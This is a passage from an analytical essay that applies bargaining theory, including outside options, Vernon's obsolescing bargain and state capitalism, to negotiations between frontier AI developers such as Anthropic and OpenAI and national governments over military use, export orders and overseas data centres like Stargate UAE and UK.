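Over the next few years the government builds its work around the model and lets its contracts with other suppliers lapse. It would now get nothing without a deal, so 90 units are left to share, and the developer ends up with 55 units and the government with 45. The developer has recovered 10 of the 15 units it lost, although the government has as much legal power over it as before.

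Coercion and dependence both work by changing what each side would have without a deal. If the two sides are dividing 100 units, the developer gets 50 + (D1 − D2)/2, where D1 is the developer's outside option and D2 is the government's. Only the difference between the two matters, so a threat that would hurt both sides equally gains nothing. For example, if closing foreign markets would lower only the developer's outside option by 10 units, an even split would become 45 to 55 in the government's favor. If the government also lost 10 units through lower tax revenue and angry allies, the split would stay at 50 to 50.

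The example also shows why a developer's satisfaction with a deal is poor evidence that it agreed freely. When the government gains its power over foreign markets, the developer's payoff falls from 60 to 45, but its gain compared with refusing rises from 20 to 35. The developer could therefore truthfully tell its shareholders that the agreement has become more valuable to the company, even though the company is worse off.

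Economists disagree about whether outside options work exactly this way. In *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), Binmore, Shaked and Sutton compared Nash's rule with the prediction that an outside option has no effect unless it is better than what the party would get by continuing to negotiate. The second prediction performed well. It suggests an even split in the table's first row, because neither 40 nor 20 is better than 50. On this view, the parties' income during the dispute matters more than what they could get by leaving for good. For AI developers the difference may be small, since an export order cuts their income both during the dispute and afterwards.

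### The older formula

Earlier scholars often set both outside options to zero and represented bargaining power with a single number, β. The parties then maximise X1^β × X2, which gives the firm a share of β/(1 + β). The 60 to 40 split in the example requires a β of 1.5, a 45 to 55 split requires about 0.82, and a 55 to 45 split requires about 1.22.

So the older formula can reproduce all three results, but only if the researcher chooses a new β each time. The formula doesn't explain why β fell when the government gained power over exports or rose when the government became dependent. In the version that Bhaumik and colleagues use, these changes follow from the outside options, which a researcher can at least try to observe. Economists can also combine the two approaches and use β for differences in patience or negotiating skill. That is more realistic, but it brings back a number that the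 researcher can adjust to fit the result.

### What the government wants

The 100 units hide an awkward question, since a government does not have a single bank balance. Bhaumik and colleagues describe what it is trying to maximise as

U = a × (citizens' welfare) + (1 − a) × (private benefits to the elite)

Citizens' welfare is the sum of how well off each person is. Private benefits are whatever helps the elite, meaning the people in power and the groups they rely on, such as money, privileges or a better chance of staying in office. The weight a runs from 0, for a government that cares only about the elite, to 1, for a government that cares only about its citizens.

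Suppose a government must choose between two offers from developers. One would improve hospitals and is worth 30 to citizens and nothing to the elite. The other is a surveillance system worth 10 to citizens, through lower crime, and 25 to the elite, who can use it to watch their opponents. The government gives weight a to citizens' gains and 1 − a to the elite's. If a is 0.8, the hospital offer scores 24 and the surveillance offer 13. If a is 0.3, the hospital offer scores 9 and the surveillance offer 20.5. The government switches to surveillance once a falls below about 0.56.

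Bhaumik and colleagues expect the weight a to be higher in democracies, where citizens can vote governments out. They cite estimates that put it higher in the United States than in China or Turkey, and higher in Turkey under democratic governments than under dictatorship. But they acknowledge that some autocrats care about growth and that most democracies let some benefits go to insiders. The weight also affects the government's outside option. If a is low, a mediocre domestic company with ties to the ruling party may be a better alternative than a superior foreign one.

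Differences in goals can matter even when outside options are similar. Bhaumik and colleagues cite the carmaker Daimler, which had few comparable alternatives to either the American or the Chinese market. China required Daimler to work with local partners and support national industrial policy. In the United States, the company set up a wholly owned subsidiary after an ordinary negotiation over jobs and subsidies.

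The formula fits national security less well. An export ban on an AI model may protect citizens from cyberattacks, help the president look tough, or both. An outsider who sees only the ban cannot work out the value of *a*. The formula is most useful for comparing governments over many decisions, and much less useful for explaining a single order.

### Finding a developer's outside option

Nobody publishes a figure for D1. Anthropic's filing for its share sale comes closer than most documents because the company had to tell investors about its income, obligations and risks. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely warn about policy changes, particularly if they sell to governments. Such warnings are weaker evidence than figures and past events, because they are easy to make and rarely come with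 probabilities.

A developer's direct loss from refusing a government customer is the revenue from that customer. Anthropic's military award had a ceiling of $200 million, little more than 1 percent of the company's revenue in a single quarter of 2026, so the Pentagon had little power over it as a customer. The indirect losses could be much larger. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to ask for extra protection in their contracts.

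Foreign revenue indicates how much of a developer's income a government could threaten by closing markets. The Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 reported in *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. If that share held in the third quarter of 2026, foreign sales that quarter were about $5.7 billion. The site also reported that about 47 percent of 2025 sales came through partners such as Amazon and Google. Those companies have their own business with Washington, so a government might also threaten a developer's sales through them.

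An export order can put more than a third of revenue at risk. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the June 2026 order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even for Americans, to be sure of complying. US export rules may explain why. Zhou notes that people of certain nationalities may need authorisation to use controlled technology even inside the United States, and a developer cannot easily check every user's nationality. Anthropic warned that similar restrictions could return, last longer or cover more models.

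A developer with savings can hold out longer. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, which could nominally replace the lost foreign revenue for more than five years, but the company's computing commitments would cause financial trouble sooner.

A firm's bargaining power also depends on timing. In June Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Semafor pointed out how hard it would be to list a company worth nearly $1 trillion while a key product was off the market. A delay that would have been tolerable a year earlier had become very expensive. But Semafor also noted that most of Anthropic's earlier fights with the White House had improved its reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire. Walking away can therefore help a firm recruit, even if it loses revenue.

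The government might also threaten to seize the company. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, notes that the US Constitution lets the government take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". He suggests that it might gain control of Anthropic for far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which the company hoped to sell shares. Anthropic's structure could make this easier, since two classes of its stock carry a lot of control but no claim on profits, and a court might not value them highly. The threat alone would weaken the founders' outside option if they took it seriously. But a seizure could also drive away the researchers, which would leave the government with a less valuable company.

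### Finding the government's outside option

A government's most obvious alternative is a competing supplier. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Department of War (the renamed Pentagon) announced it had switched at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models after its dispute with Anthropic over military use. The department said it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". The switch suggests that it had a fairly strong outside option, which it was improving each month.

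The announcement was also part of the dispute, so the department had good reason to make leaving Anthropic sound easy. It did not say how well the replacements worked. Up to a third of the workflows still used Anthropic's models about four months after the president had ordered agencies to stop using them, and these may have been the hardest to move. A better measure of the department's outside option would be how long each task takes to transfer and how much worse the new model performs it.

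A government that can't reach a deal with a developer can still download an open-weight model and run it on its own chips. This fallback is less useful the further the best open model lags behind the best closed one at the work the government needs done. The gap may not matter for translating tax forms, but a model that is six months behind could be nearly useless for finding flaws in an enemy's software. The American government also has political reasons to avoid Chinese open models that a Southeast Asian government might be willing to use.

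### Do the state and the firm each act as one?

Nash's rule treats each side as one person with one set of preferences. *Bargains Old and New* (Levy and Prakash, 2003) objects that a state may be represented by several departments with conflicting interests, and that campaign groups and international organisations also bargain. The paper argues that with so many parties and kinds of power, the outcome is partly indeterminate. The US government's treatment of Anthropic fits this description. The Pentagon, the Commerce Department, the White House and the courts did not all have the same outside option, and soldiers who relied on Claude would have lost more from a break with the company than the officials who demanded it.

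Developers are divided internally too. Anthropic told investors that a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company would generally choose the majority of the company's board. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Employees have a separate class of shares with limited voting rights, and Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' profits against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The trust might accept a loss that shareholders would refuse.

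Bhaumik and colleagues partly address the problem that a government may not act as a single party. They model two parties for simplicity but say that the model can accommodate more. Their weight a also allows for a government that serves several groups at once. A researcher can also treat whoever has the final say as the bargaining party and everyone else as a constraint. This approach works for a presidential order but less well for a dispute that passes through three departments and two courts.

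Division can also make a party stronger. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who cannot make a concession may get more, because the other side knows it is pointless to ask for one. A chief executive who can say that the trust would never approve autonomous weapons has an advantage over one who has the power to approve them. A divided government's threats, however, are less convincing when carrying them out would hurt one of its own departments.

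### Do they know each other's options?

If both sides know all four numbers in Nash's formula, they should reach a deal whenever there is something to gain, and do so immediately, since delay only wastes value. The long dispute over military use and the suspension of two models in June are hard to explain under that assumption.

Mistakes about the other side's outside option would explain failed negotiations. Suppose a government and a developer are dividing 100 units. The government thinks the developer's outside option is worth 10 and offers it 45, but the developer could get 50 elsewhere, so it refuses. If the government's own outside option is worth 20, its mistake loses the two sides a combined 30 units.

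Such mistakes are likely in AI because the developer knows best what its unreleased models can do, while only the government knows which secret operations depend on them. Both sides also have reasons to exaggerate their alternatives. Eden and colleagues add that firms and governments with very different institutions find it harder to judge each other's resources, which should make errors more common when an American developer negotiates abroad.

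Deadlocks can correct some of these errors, though they also do damage. The Pentagon tried to replace Claude and learned how quickly it could. In June, Anthropic showed that it would switch off two models worldwide to comply with an export order. A developer that sells shares to the public must also publish regular accounts, so the government can see the developer's finances more clearly than the developer can see the government's alternatives. Nash's rule is therefore more plausible for later rounds of a long relationship than for the first serious quarrel.

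### Can power be measured before the outcome?

Theories of power can easily become circular. Eden and colleagues expect the outcome to favour the party with the most actual bargaining power, and define the winner as the party that comes closest to its goals. If a researcher infers who had more power from who won, no result could disprove the theory. Some older studies came close to this by measuring bargaining success as the share of a subsidiary that the foreign firm kept. The β formula has the same weakness if researchers can only infer β from the split.

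Analysts can measure each side's alternatives before talks begin, using revenue shares, the number of qualified suppliers and the months needed to replace a model, none of which depend on the negotiation. General measures of size are inadequate. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that a country's power in AI depends more on its place in the supply chain than on the size of its economy or army. For example, China is the largest source of raw silicon but relies on Germany and South Korea to purify about 69 percent of what it uses.

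Even accurate measurements go out of date, sometimes because of the bargaining itself. Liu recalls that when Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own production. Japan weakened its bargaining power by using it, so a 2018 measurement of South Korea's dependence would have been accurate for that dispute but too high for the next one.

Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 is consistent with the theory. In February it refused the Pentagon, a small customer, and in June it complied at once with an export order that threatened much more of its revenue. But the revenue figures only became public in the autumn, after both events. The export order was also legally binding, so the company might have obeyed it whatever its alternatives. A fairer test would use a developer's published accounts to predict, before its next dispute, which demands it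 will refuse.

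## The obsolescing bargain

A company's outside options change over the life of an investment. A copper company that has not yet chosen a country can negotiate with several governments, but once it has dug a mine, it cannot move the mine elsewhere. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon based the theory of the obsolescing bargain on this change, drawing on a Harvard study of 187 of the largest American multinationals. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) traces how Vernon developed the argument over the next three decades.

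### Vernon's mechanism

As Eden and colleagues summarise it, the company starts with the advantage. It can invest in another country, or it has skills and equipment that the host country lacks, so the host offers low taxes and other favours to attract it. The company then spends heavily on shafts, wells and railways. These assets are sunk, meaning they lose most of their value if the owner leaves, and the host can now threaten them.

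The host also tends to become less happy with the deal. The mine may earn far more than either side expected, and the public sees the profits going to shareholders abroad. Meanwhile, local engineers learn the work and local companies start to compete, so the government needs the foreign owner less. Eventually it reopens the deal, and may raise taxes, demand a share of the company or seize the mine.

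The government need not have planned this from the start. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015) models a country that shares the income from a natural resource with a foreign company. The ruling group, whether an elected majority or a small elite, gives the other group just enough to prevent a revolt, and so keeps every additional visible dollar that stays in the country. At first, a larger share for the company can benefit both sides because it encourages the company to invest more. But as the country develops and needs foreign skills less, the company share that suits the host falls, and the original terms look too generous.

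Economists call the obsolescing bargain a hold-up problem, in which one side has to invest first and the other can then change the terms. A company that sees this coming may stay away, which also hurts the host country. A host can reassure investors by signing a bilateral investment treaty that limits its freedom to alter a deal. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal argue that such treaties can still leave poor countries worse off, because when a few countries sign, they may push all the others into signing too.

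### Evidence from mines and factories

The nationalisations of the early 1970s seemed to confirm Vernon's theory, but some companies lost more than others. Eden and colleagues describe Theodore Moran's 1973 study of two American copper companies that Chile nationalised in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, and it received nearly full compensation. Anaconda had no domestic allies and received nothing. Moran concluded that companies could protect themselves by having less at risk and by making a seizure more damaging to the host country.

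The comparison is persuasive because the country, the industry and the year were the same. However, it covers only two companies, and Kennecott still lost its mines, although its allies helped it get paid afterwards.

The largest of the classic tests, Kobrin's (1987) *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Kobrin treated the parent company's share of ownership as a sign of how well it had bargained, since host governments often pressed foreign firms to take local partners. A share cannot exceed 100 percent, so two parents with full ownership may have differed in bargaining power without the data showing it. The study therefore used a Tobit model, a statistical method for data with a ceiling.

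Kobrin found that bargaining power explained ownership well, but that manufacturers did not face the steady loss of power seen in mining and oil. Host countries could gain power where the technology was mature and the subsidiary had few links to the parent's factories in other countries. The company's power eroded very slowly, and could even grow, where technology kept changing and production was spread over many countries.

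Kobrin compared subsidiaries across countries and industries rather than following each one over time, so his conclusion about erosion is indirect. Brazil and Mexico provided a third of the observations, although allowing for them separately barely changed the results. Ownership is also a crude measure of bargaining success because it doesn't account for what each side wanted. A 60 percent share for the parent means the host mostly got its way if the parent wanted 100 percent and the host wanted it to have 50, but it means the parent mostly did if those figures were 66 and 40.

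In the Mexican car industry, power shifted from the government to foreign carmakers, the opposite of what Vernon predicted. Eden and colleagues report that Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe, in a 1979 study, found the government strongest when the carmakers were trying to enter, because they wanted access to Mexican buyers. The carmakers gained power once local suppliers and dealers relied on them. The government also wanted to keep their goodwill because it hoped for further technology from them.

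Evidence from India fits Vernon's theory better. Vachani (1995), in *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory*, followed individual manufacturing companies for fifteen years after India passed restrictive legislation and tested nine possible influences on their ownership shares. The bargain did obsolesce, and American companies kept a smaller part of their original ownership than British and other European companies did. Vachani also found that some factors associated with a high share at one moment mattered less for keeping it over time, or had a different effect. According to Eden and colleagues, companies with more advanced technology and larger investments kept more of their ownership.

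Vachani's findings may be compatible with Kobrin's. The Indian companies lost ground after a change in the law, which can happen in any industry, while Kobrin looked for a loss of power inherent in manufacturing. Together, the studies suggest that sunk assets give a host an opportunity, and that whether the host takes it depends on what else the company can offer or withhold.

### Why manufacturers kept better terms

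Factories are usually smaller than mines and easier to move, and the knowledge behind their products is harder for competitors to copy. A host government that seizes a copper mine has copper to sell, but if it seizes a plant that makes gearboxes for one carmaker, only that carmaker wants the product.

Manufacturers can also stop the bargain from decaying by supplying a stream of new investments, because a government that mistreats a company over its old plant may lose the new one (Eden and Molot, 2002, *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains*). Companies also spread production over several sites and form alliances with local firms.

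Eden and Molot's own case adds the effect of competitors on bargaining. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had dominated the Canadian car industry since the 1920s and had become insiders by the time Honda, Toyota and Hyundai opened plants there in the mid-1980s. The new arrivals gave the government more companies to choose from, but it also had to deal with established firms that had long experience of Canadian politics. A developer that enters a country early may gain a similar advantage over later ones.

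According to Kobrin, Vernon had already noted in *Sovereignty at Bay* that companies could regain their original advantage when an industry's technology became more demanding. For example, oil companies recovered some bargaining power when drilling moved into deep water, because few governments could manage it alone. The important distinction is therefore whether a host can run an asset without the company, which does not always depend on whether the asset is a mine or a factory.

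### Two tiers of bargaining

By the end of the twentieth century, governments were negotiating with one another about how to treat foreign investors. Ramamurti (2001), in *The Obsolescing 'Bargaining Model'?*, argued that this had made the traditional model obsolete and proposed a two-tier model. In the first tier, the home and host governments agree on general rules for investment, directly or through international institutions. In the second, the company and the host government negotiate a particular project within those rules. Ramamurti expected the first tier to liberalize investment more in some industries and between some pairs of countries than others.

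Two-tier bargaining changes Vernon's sequence because a host that reopens a deal with a company may also break an agreement with that company's government, and so risk losing other investment, aid or trade. The home government effectively becomes a guarantor of the deal, whether or not the company asked it to.

Ramamurti was concerned with how far hosts would open up to foreign investment. The model needs adjusting for AI data centres, because the first tier also settles how far the home state will allow exports of the chips they need. The same agreement can therefore protect a developer from the host and limit what the developer may offer the host.

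### A data centre abroad

Suppose a developer is considering a data centre in a foreign country. In this invented example, the site would yield 100 over its life and cost 50 to build, and the developer could net 10 by building elsewhere. The host country has no other investor, so its outside option is 0.

Under Nash's rule, each side gets its outside option plus half of whatever is left. Before construction, the two sides have 50 to share after costs. The developer gets 10 for its outside option and they split the remaining 40, so the developer nets 30 and the host gets 20. The developer might keep 80 of the site's income, which covers the 50 it spends, and pay the host the other 20 in taxes and fees.

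Once the developer has spent the 50 on construction, the whole 100 is open to negotiation. If the talks fail, the developer can leave with chips worth 20, and the host can let the building to another tenant, which is worth 10 to it. They split the remaining 70 evenly, so the developer gets 55 and the host gets 45. After subtracting the 50 it spent, the developer nets only 5.

| Situation | Amount to share | Developer's outside option | Host's outside option | Host gets | Developer nets |
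|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before building | 50 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| After building | 100 | 20 | 10 | 45 | 5 |
| After building, with a threat from the home state | 100 | 20 | −30 | 25 | 25 |

A developer that foresees this will build elsewhere and net 10. The host then gets nothing, although it could have had 20, so it would benefit from being unable to reopen the deal.

The home state can solve this problem by threatening to cut off chips and models if the host seizes the site. The host would then lose services its ministries and companies already use, which lowers its outside option to −30. The developer now gets 75 of the 100 and nets 25, so it builds, and the host gets 25 instead of nothing. A host might therefore welcome the home state's power before construction and resent it afterwards.

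The threat can work even if the host is not certain that the home state would carry it out. If the host puts that probability at p, the host's outside option is 10 − 40p, and the developer nets at least the 10 it could earn elsewhere as long as p is 0.25 or more. When p is 0.5, the developer receives 65 and the host 35, and the developer nets 15.

The developer's outside option of 20 for movable chips assumes that the host lets the chips leave, but customs officers can stop them. If they would, and the home state makes no threat, the outside option falls to 0. The split then becomes 45 to 55, and the developer loses 5 on the whole project.

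### Stargate UAE

The first foreign branch of OpenAI's Stargate project is in Abu Dhabi, and its terms fit the two tiers closely. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments presented plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus under a new agreement between them. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies. The governments reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and approved providers, and the UAE promised to prevent diversion of the technology.

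OpenAI's own deal followed about a week later. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus, with 200 megawatts due in 2026 and Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank among the partners. In return for access, the UAE agreed to match every dollar it invested in the Abu Dhabi project with another for AI infrastructure in the United States, according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025). The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

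In Vernon's theory, the foreign firm builds the immovable asset. In this case, an Emirati company builds the data centre, and foreign companies supply the chips and AI models. The data centre is of little use without chips, so once construction began, the host had a great deal to lose if the chips were withheld.

Washington used this advantage. In October 2025, Tom's Hardware relayed a report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, would not approve Nvidia's export licences until the UAE had finalised its promised investments in the United States. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reports that the first licences soon went to American customers such as Oracle. They left out G42, although the May agreement covered up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth eventually going to G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants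 Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.

G42 had little to bargain with. Its security measures already met industry standards, which left few improvements to offer, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. The U.S. Department of Commerce then approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for G42, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). G42 had earlier sought 100,000 a year, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

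On 14 July 2026, the Commerce Department moved the UAE into the same export category as long-standing NATO allies. According to Just Security, this gave G42 nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips, apparently without any new security commitments from the UAE.

The host got better terms after the project had started, as Vernon predicted, but earlier than his theory suggests. The first buildings were unfinished, and only a first batch of chips had reached G42. The concession also came from the American government rather than from OpenAI. Just Security suggests that Washington wanted to revive the investments and reward a supporter in the war with Iran. It also notes that Trump's family had financial ties to G42's royal owner through a cryptocurrency firm. Either motive explains the new rule better than the threat of a seizure does.

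The July rule could still weaken developers later. The earlier licences came with conditions that Washington could enforce, and Just Security argues that the United States now has less legal authority over what happens in Emirati data centres. In the invented example, the host would think a cut-off less likely and ask for more. However, Washington could tighten the rules again, and the UAE would still need American companies for its next chips.

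The war has affected the project more than any renegotiation has. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials were revising the plan for a single 5-gigawatt campus and would probably spread later phases across the country. Vernon's model does not include a third party that destroys the asset, but an attack changes the bargain because a more dangerous site is worth less to investors, so the host has to offer more for the next phase.

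*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimated the size of this effect with a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. The UAE offered the best returns before the model accounted for the war. When the model added a year's delay, 20 percent higher non-IT construction costs and expensive war insurance, the UAE fell to sixth, about 7.8 percent behind the United States.

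Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that G42's data-centre company had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts by early December 2026. The buildings were entering commissioning, the testing before normal use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Vernon's prediction about finished assets can't be tested here until the site is running. It would gain support if the UAE then demanded higher rents or more computing power for local users without any change in American policy.

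The two sides may become more closely tied before then. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports new OpenAI agreements with the Abu Dhabi government, energy companies and state investment institutions. Regional funds were also reportedly discussing a possible financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If Emirati funds owned part of OpenAI, the UAE would lose some of its own money by treating the company badly. Eden and colleagues mention involving a host government in the venture as this kind of protection. Part-ownership could also give the host more influence over the company.

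### Stargate UK

Britain's experience was almost the opposite, because OpenAI withdrew before it had much to lose. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) announced a partnership with Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale to run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain, particularly for uses where jurisdiction matters.

OpenAI's commitment was small and conditional. Computer Weekly quotes Nscale's announcement that OpenAI would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, with the possibility of 31,000 later. Because OpenAI had promised only to explore buying, it could back out with little consequence.

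OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Computer Weekly reports that OpenAI's concerns about regulation centred on copyright. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, July 2026) relays the Guardian's finding that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before the project was announced. An earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard and no sign of construction where the supercomputer was supposed to go.

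This fits the first step of Vernon's theory. A company that has not yet built anything can wait, and it can tell the government publicly what would change its mind. Britain had no asset to threaten. But OpenAI may have paused to save money rather than to bargain. Bloomberg connects the pause to OpenAI's effort to limit spending before a share sale, and Semafor notes that the company was not planning to expand its main Stargate site in Texas either. If OpenAI wanted to spend less, concessions on copyright would not have brought it back.

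Data centres also take a long time to open in Britain, a problem that tax breaks would not solve. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large one takes about 34 months from project approval to first operation, compared with 22 in the UAE before the war. In their American example, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt site about $550 million, much more than losing typical state tax incentives would. In October 2026 Microsoft also gave up its plans at a large Nscale data centre, citing concerns about the power supply (Collins, 2026, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*). Microsoft was the only customer Nscale had publicly announced there.

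Local builders carry much of the risk in both countries. A developer that rents space can leave when its contract allows, while G42 or Nscale still has the building. Developers can also reach customers through a cloud company. Fortune (2025) describes how Microsoft, as part of a planned $15.2 billion investment in the UAE, offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic on its own chips there. Anthropic gets Gulf customers this way without building anything there.

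### What a host could do with a seized data centre

Data centres resemble Kobrin's high-technology factories more than Vernon's mines, mostly because of the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that computing equipment accounts for most of the capital cost and that the chips usually arrive at the end of construction. A host that reopens the deal while the building is still empty threatens only a small part of the planned investment. The developer is most vulnerable just after the chips arrive, when a 100-megawatt site can earn nearly $200 million a month and even a short power cut is expensive.

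Companies replace chips and servers every three to six years. As the chips age, the host has less to gain by reopening the deal, but the developer also has less to save by removing them. More importantly, the developer soon has to decide where to put the next set. In the invented example, reopening the deal raises the host's share from 20 to 45 when the home state makes no threat. If the developer then installs its next two generations of chips elsewhere, the host loses 20 each time, for a total loss of 40 against a gain of 25.

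This calculation depends on the government being patient, since an official who expects to lose office next year may prefer the 25. It also depends on chips continuing to improve. If progress slowed and ten-year-old chips were still useful, a seized data centre would keep its value for longer, and the host would have less reason to wait for new chips.

A developer can also protect itself by keeping its newest weights at home, so that a host that seized the site would have to run older or open-weight models. This protects the developer less when open-weight models are close to the frontier, and it does not protect any weights stored on the site.

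The host's best asset may be electricity. Grid connections and power plants outlast several generations of chips, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that companies would pay at least double American power prices to start one year sooner. A government with a powered site could therefore attract another developer more easily than the example assumes. If that option were worth 40 instead of 10, and the home state made no threat, the developer would get 40 of the 100 and lose 10 overall. The bargain is likely to obsolesce when electricity is scarce, the host owns the connection and several developers want it. It should be more stable when chips are scarce, because the developer or its home state controls what the host needs next.

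### The home state's demands

Most of the frontier developers' sunk assets are in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the country had around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing power in 2025. If an immovable investment gives a government power over its owner, the American government should have far more power over these developers than any foreign host government.

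In his last book, *In the Hurricane's Eye* (1998), Vernon treated the friendly relations of the 1990s as a temporary calm and expected new tensions between companies and their home countries. He described host governments asking a company that has settled in, "What have you done for me lately?" Eden reads the question as applying also to the governments of rich countries, which were demanding more from the multinationals within their borders. On this reading, the obsolescing bargain extended to companies' home countries.

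Vernon thought European and Asian companies were more closely tied to their governments than American ones. Washington's treatment of Anthropic suggests that this difference has narrowed among AI companies.

A developer has less outside protection at home than abroad, because the government that would back it against a foreign host is now the one reopening the deal. Investment treaties protect foreign investors, and Kennecott could look for allies outside Chile. An American developer in a dispute with its own government has to rely mainly on American courts, Congress, voters and its business partners.

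Developers often don't own the data centres they use, so a government order that left the machines idle would also hurt Amazon and other suppliers. This gives those partners a reason to defend the developer. But Amazon's reported part in the June order against Anthropic shows that a supplier may not take the developer's side. Kennecott's approach works only if the allies lose more from the government's action than they gain.

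The word "hostage" is slightly misleading, because Washington pressured Anthropic in 2026 without threatening any data centres. Data centres keep a developer in the country, where the government can use its other powers.

The state may also become dependent on the developers, as Mexico did on its carmakers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 percent of national output. A president who stopped that spending would hurt builders, power companies and investors as well as developers. Government departments also build their work around particular models.

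The evidence for dependence on any single developer is weaker. Even if the Department of War exaggerated how easily it was replacing Anthropic's models, they were still easier to replace than a car factory, which Mexico could not have replaced in a few months. The American state probably depends much more on frontier developers as a group than on any one of them. The developers could use that dependence in a dispute only by refusing the same demand together, and any developer that accepts it can win the business.

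Developers keep some power at home because the government wants their next investment, as host governments did with foreign manufacturers. Grid shortages, slow permits and local opposition are already making American construction harder. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that one extra year of delay would drop the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries they compare. But a developer keeps this power only while it is still expanding and could plausibly build some of its new capacity elsewhere. If demand for AI levelled off and construction stopped, its data centres would weaken its bargaining position much as mines did in Vernon's account, except that the demands would come from its own government.

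## State capitalism and control without ownership

A government that dislikes the terms a company offers may try to control the company instead of bargaining with it. In a state-capitalist economy, the state steers firms for political ends through ownership, finance, licences or party ties. Much of the recent work on state capitalism is about companies in which the government holds few shares or none, so it may apply to the leading AI developers, most of which are owned by private investors.

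### Majority owners, minority owners and the party

*Leviathan in Business* (Musacchio and Lazzarini, 2012) defines state capitalism as widespread government influence through shareholdings, subsidised credit or other privileges. It distinguishes majority from minority state ownership. A government that owns a majority usually picks the directors and managers, as at oil companies such as Sinopec and Saudi Aramco. A government with a minority stake invests through development banks, pension funds or sovereign wealth funds, or keeps some shares in companies it has privatised.

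Minority state ownership is common in rich countries too. In 2005 the German government held only a minority of the shares in 20 of its 37 state-linked companies, and the French government in 33 of 100. Some governments also kept "golden shares" that let them veto particular decisions, so a government can have more control than the size of its shareholding indicates.

A small state holding can also help a company. Inoue, Lazzarini and Musacchio, in *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder*, found that stakes held by Brazil's development bank raised companies' return on assets. They see such stakes as a remedy for weak institutions that make it costly to do business. An AI developer that private investors are competing to fund would probably gain less from a state stake.

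Under China's older form of state capitalism, the government mainly tried to make large state enterprises richer and more efficient. China has since moved towards a more intrusive party-state capitalism, under which private companies and their founders also have to show political loyalty. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, in *Party-state capitalism in China*, argue that the Communist Party now puts its political survival ahead of economic development. Rithmire (2020) describes a party-state that encroaches on markets, blends state and private ownership, and brings politics into its dealings with foreign companies.

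In *The US–China rivalry and the emergence of state platform capitalism*, Rolf and Schindler apply the idea to the United States and China. They argue that digital platforms have concentrated business power in both countries, and that the two states increasingly direct this power towards their own geopolitical ends. The companies also benefit, because their home government can protect them from foreign regulators and help them win customers. The theory fits a developer's diplomatically supported sales abroad better than it fits Anthropic's quarrels with Washington.

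### What ownership does to the bargain

A majority state-owned company has a weak outside option, because the government can replace managers who try to walk away. The managers may still have some power if they understand the business better than the officials who supervise them.

Minority ownership can weaken a government's threats against a developer. Suppose a government threatens an export ban that would cost the developer 20 units. If the government owns no shares, the threat is worth half the damage to it under Nash's rule, or 10. If it owns a tenth of the developer, the ban would cost the government 2 and the other shareholders 18, so the threat is worth half the difference, or 8. If it owns half, the government and the other shareholders would each lose 10, so the threat is worth nothing.

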